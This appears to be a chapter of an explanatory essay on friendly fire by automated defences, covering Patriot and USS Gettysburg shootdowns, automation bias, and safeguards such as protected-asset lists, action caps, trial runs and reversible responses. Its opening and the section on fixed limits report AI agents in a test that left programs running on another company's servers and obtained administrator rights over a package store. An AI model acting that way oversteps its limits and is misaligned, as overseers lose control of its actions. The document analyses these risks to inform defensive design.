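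The incidents are much weaker evidence that such agents could survive on their own. The agents left programs running on Hugging Face's servers, but the models directing the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and they stopped when OpenAI shut them down. A weapon meant to work behind enemy lines could not depend on a link to its owner, and would have to carry its model or run it on captured machines. Kott's agent for NATO would have some ability to do this, but it is only a design.

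The incidents also do not show what would happen in an attack on a power grid. The agents were looking for information about a test and caused little lasting damage in the process. Whether states would release such weapons is a political question. A laboratory accident does not help answer it, although it may make officials more aware of the danger or more interested in the capability.

Defensive AI, one of the remedies, helps only if the defender can use it during the attack, and the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused its requests. A power company planning to rely on a commercial model would need to find out beforehand whether the model will examine hostile code, and also keep a model that it can run on its own machines.

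## Human supervision and fixed limits as safeguards

The people watching OpenAI's agents let the test continue after the alarm in June. Many organisations still rely on a person in charge to stop a defence from harming its own side. Air defence is a good test of whether that works, because its crews have long depended on software to pick out targets, and governments hold inquiries when a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft.

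### The British Tornado, 23 March 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and its crew can launch missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the job of Patriot batteries was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, not generally to attack aircraft. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

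On 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery's crew had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF board of inquiry, the computer recognised hostile missiles by characteristics such as their flight profile and the lack of a reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a ground station sends a signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types that exist worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight met those criteria, and it did not reply to the IFF signal.

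The crew's radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They got no IFF reply and fired, as the rules of engagement allowed. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training focused on generic threats rather than false alarms.

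Identification had failed both in the aircraft and on the ground. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the aircrew, so they had no reason to use the procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed. The battery could also have checked a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic.

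The British board listed eight contributory factors. The US military's inquiry put more weight on the transponder. It concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, according to the Defense Department article *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Each country had some reason to look harder at the other's equipment. The British list is still more useful, because some transponders will always fail and the other seven factors determine what happens when one does.

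### The American F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to the official inquiry summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the air defence command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the fighting detected the jet, made the same mistake, and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for the battery itself.

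The matching reports made everybody "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to an NBC News report reposted by NBC News Clone as *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigators also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for preparing to launch.

The public summary did not explain why an aircraft looked like a much faster missile. But two Patriot batteries tracking the same jet did not provide independent evidence, because any feature of its flight that caused one to misidentify it could easily have the same effect on the other.

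### What the Defense Science Board concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and certainly or probably stopped every one.

The board found three shortfalls behind the friendly fire. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. The air defence systems did not share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. The board thought this much automation would be necessary under heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while the coalition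 flew some 41,000 flights.

Those figures show the base-rate problem. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or only about one in 20,000, but two of its eleven targets (nine missiles and two aircraft) were friendly.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended safe return corridors, agreed routes on which friendly aircraft could fly home without being fired at.

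The Patriot cases only partly match the pattern. Patriot was a military system that did not learn, and no adversary provoked its errors. But it was used in a setting it was poorly suited to, which is close to a new use. Although crews had to approve each launch, the system's output had already largely determined the decision, and nobody could undo the harm.

### Confirmed cases since 2024

The US Navy has since had a similar accident on a ship whose captain was firmly in charge. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman from Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea when it fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18s. The first missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

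The ship's IFF had been failing on and off, and the people on watch did not know it was not working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly". Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer directing the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

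U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training and cohesion across the group, and to a crew that did not back up its captain forcefully enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. The investigators held the captain responsible and concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available. The ship's command team had access to facts that could have saved the jet but did not put them together in time.

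The Defense Science Board's advice to give operators more control would probably have helped in 2003, but the Gettysburg's captain had that control and still made the same mistake.

US Central Command confirmed that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and that Kuwait had acknowledged it (JNS, *Kuwait shot US pilots down in ‘apparent friendly fire,’ American military says*, 2026). All six crew members survived. In September, Congressional Research Service data still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses (Valduga, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, 2026). The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays press reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired the missiles, but Central Command would not discuss those reports.

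Central Command also confirmed that a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). That finding is preliminary, and neither case is evidence about software until investigators publish more.

### Automation bias and the time problem

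People who work with a machine that is usually right tend to accept its output and stop looking for evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Greitzer and colleagues describe a related problem, overtrust or complacency, in which people trust a machine more than its reliability warrants. A complacent operator is less involved in the work, less aware of what is happening, and slower to notice a failure.

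Their example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light went out when a relief valve lost electrical power. The loss of power should have closed the valve, and the operators assumed it had, but the valve had stuck open. Other instruments showed signs of the fault, but the operators overlooked them until a new shift found it. Similarly, the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed how the computer had classified the Tornado, and the crew took the aircraft for a missile.

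Lack of time makes this worse. In their one minute, the Patriot crew could check for an IFF reply, but the computer had already used the missing reply in its classification, so repeating the check added almost nothing. A useful check needs evidence the software has not already used, such as a flight schedule or a call to someone with a different radar.

Security analysts in an office can face the same time pressure. The detector in the earlier base-rate example raises about 1,100 alarms a day, of which 99 are right. An analyst who reviews them all in an eight-hour shift has 26 seconds for each, which is only enough to read the software's description of the threat and click "approve". If the analyst rejects a fifth of the false alarms and none of the real ones, the company still acts against about 800 harmless targets a day, and only 11% of its actions are right. Rejecting 90% of the false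 alarms would raise that share to about 50%.

A company can test whether an analyst is checking alarms carefully by mixing a few known false ones into the queue and counting how many the analyst rejects. The test takes up scarce time, but it can reveal a review step that approves nearly all the false alarms and so only adds delay.

Greitzer and colleagues worried in 2009 that too much human intervention would slow the response and wear people out, while too little would remove the safeguard. They left open how much there should be, which probably depends on the action. Blocking one email needs no approval, but a person should have more than 26 seconds to decide whether to cut off a hospital ward.

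### What a network defender needs to know

The Pacific Northwest researchers trace most cyber friendly fire to defenders not knowing enough about their own networks. In one example from the researchers' own laboratory, administrators recorded a huge number of break-in attempts from a state university, which could not quickly find the cause. As the attempts increased, the administrators blocked all traffic from the university, the only option the network's configuration left them. They learned only later that the block had interrupted a research project between the laboratory's own scientists and the university.

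The researchers later listed what a defender would need to know to foresee such effects: how the network fits together, what each computer and each of its connections is for, what traffic and results are normal, how much load each part can take before it fails, and what other remedies are available. A defender should also know what harm disrupting each computer would cause.

Hardly anyone knows all this about a sizeable network. The people who plan an organisation's work often don't know which machines it runs on, and the people who run the machines often don't know what work depends on them. Cloud services make this harder to track because they move work between machines automatically. The researchers conceded that keeping up would take more than a small team.

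Their test bed was a closed network with simulated users that imitated a real company's traffic. It was meant for training administrators, who could see how their countermeasures affected the rest of the network, and for testing whether better displays prevent friendly fire.

In a small pilot, four of the laboratory's network staff each had to keep an online shop running through a recurring fault and a flood of traffic from the shop's payment company. One cut the shop off from the internet and kept doing so after the researchers explained the consequences. This participant had an extra display of network activity. Another, with the same display and more experience, traced the flood to the payment company and wanted to contact it before changing the firewall, since a block might stop customers from paying.

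The pilot had only four participants, so it could not show whether the display helped, and the researchers did not claim it did. But the pilot is a reminder that the person supposed to catch the software's mistake may make the same mistake by hand.

### Limits set in advance

A fixed limit is a rule that somebody sets in calm conditions and that the software cannot override, so nobody has to make a judgement during the attack. With the safe return corridors, for example, a crew would know to hold fire on any aircraft in a corridor without having to recognise it.

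A fixed limit has to sit outside the software it restricts. OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights over the package store that stood between them and the internet, and an agent that can do that can also edit a list of forbidden targets. If the system learns, building the limit into its training score only discourages forbidden commands, so a separate program has to block them.

### Protected assets

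The simplest limit is a list of machines, files and accounts that the software may never act on. Greitzer and colleagues illustrate the need for one by imagining the same response, switching off a hacked computer, on four machines. It delays the payroll at a government contractor and turns off life support at a hospital. The other two machines are a federal travel booking system and a control workstation at a power company, where a shutdown could lead to large fines. A detector that finds the same intrusion on all four has no basis for treating them differently unless someone has specified what each machine does.

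The same idea works for files. If McAfee's program had been set never to quarantine files identical to Microsoft's originals, it would have left svchost.exe alone even though the signature matched it. The list would need to hold each file's fingerprint, not just its name, because malware can use the same name.

The main difficulty is keeping the list complete. In March 2008 the Hatch nuclear plant in the United States shut down for 48 hours after an update to a computer on its business network. Restarting that computer reset values on the plant's control system, which triggered a safety alarm. A defensive response that restarted the same computer could have had the same effect, and a list that named only the control system would not have prevented it. The list therefore has to include whatever the important machines depend on, which defenders tend not to know.

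An intruder who learns which machines are on the list will try to work from one of them, so the software should still monitor those machines even though it may not act on them. It can send their alarms to a person, who will have time to investigate them properly if the list is short.

### Caps on the number of actions

A cap stops the software after a set number of actions in an hour and calls in a person. It limits the damage when a bad rule or a misled model starts treating large numbers of harmless things as hostile. The circuit breaker in ISACA's scenario of the two fighting agents works this way.

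The trade-off is easy to calculate. Suppose staff take two hours to notice a bad rule, and a real outbreak has infected 500 machines.

| Cap on isolations per hour | Healthy machines isolated before staff notice | Time to isolate 500 infected machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20 | 50 hours |
| 100 | 200 | 5 hours |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 30 minutes |

The last column is optimistic, because a real outbreak would keep spreading while the software waited. No single cap works well in both situations. A cap of 100 with an immediate call to the person on duty is probably better than either extreme, but that person would still have to decide quickly whether to lift the cap, so the time problem would remain.

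A cap also requires counting the actions in one place. Each copy of McAfee's program quarantined one file on its own computer, so a cap on each copy would have made no difference. However, a computer that has lost its connection cannot report to a central counter. A cap would not have saved the Tornado either, because the battery made only one mistake.

An attacker can use up the allowance with noisy but worthless intrusions before the real attack begins. Giving each part of the network its own allowance makes this harder, as does giving the strongest alarms priority.

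### Trial running without power to act

A trial run, in which the software only records what it would have done, is useful for any automated defence, not just one trained in a simulator, because it reveals responses that are far broader than anyone intended. The Pacific Northwest laboratory evaluated a tool that disabled a network port whenever it detected malicious traffic coming from it. This usually worked, but if the equipment that controlled the port had failed, the tool disabled the next port up that it could reach, along with everything connected to it. In one instance it would have cut off a whole building.

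The software protects nobody during the trial, and somebody has to check its decisions. A short trial is also a poor test for rare mistakes. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* actions is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*. So 300 recorded actions without a mistake only make it likely that the error rate is below 1%. To be equally sure of a rate below 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 actions without a mistake, which takes 300 days at 100 actions a day.

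Testing software before release is a weaker safeguard when the software keeps learning, because the version in use may have changed since the trial. One safeguard is to run a retrained copy on trial alongside the version in use and compare their decisions before switching over. This gives up some of the speed that learning in use was supposed to provide.

An intruder who knows about the trial can attack while the software cannot act, or behave in a way that makes the software look reliable until the company switches it on. If the software learns during the trial, the intruder can also poison the data it learns from while its mistakes do not yet harm anyone.

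### Reversible actions first

Greitzer and colleagues thought counter-attacks were unsuitable for automation because they are meant to do damage, while firewall changes seemed acceptable because the organisation could repair any harm itself. The same distinction applies within a single network. The software might first block a suspicious laptop's access to the file server, then isolate the laptop if more evidence appears, and leave wiping it to a person.

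This limit deals with mistakes that nobody can undo and also changes when acting is worthwhile. Suppose, in the earlier rule for weighing a false alarm against a missed attack, that ignoring a real attack does 100 units of harm. A mild response that does 1 unit of harm when it is mistaken is worthwhile if the alarm has more than about a 1% chance of being right. Wiping the laptop, which does 50 units of harm when it is mistaken, is worthwhile only if that chance is above 33%.

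But with a threshold of 1%, about 99 of every 100 actions taken near it affect something harmless. Although each does little damage, together they may do more than the occasional drastic mistake, especially if the people affected don't know that anything has been blocked and so never ask for it back. Mild responses also leave the intruder partly in place and may alert them that they have been noticed.

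A low threshold makes the response easy for an adversary to provoke. Letting blocks expire automatically is a sensible way to correct errors that nobody reports, but an intruder can wait until the block expires. An intruder who gains control of the undo function can release the malware again.

An undo function also has to work in the conditions that the mistake creates. McAfee's quarantine of svchost.exe was reversible in principle, but it cut the network connection that administrators needed to reverse it remotely. A company can test for this by quarantining an important file on a spare computer, unplugging the network cable, and checking whether anyone can restore it.
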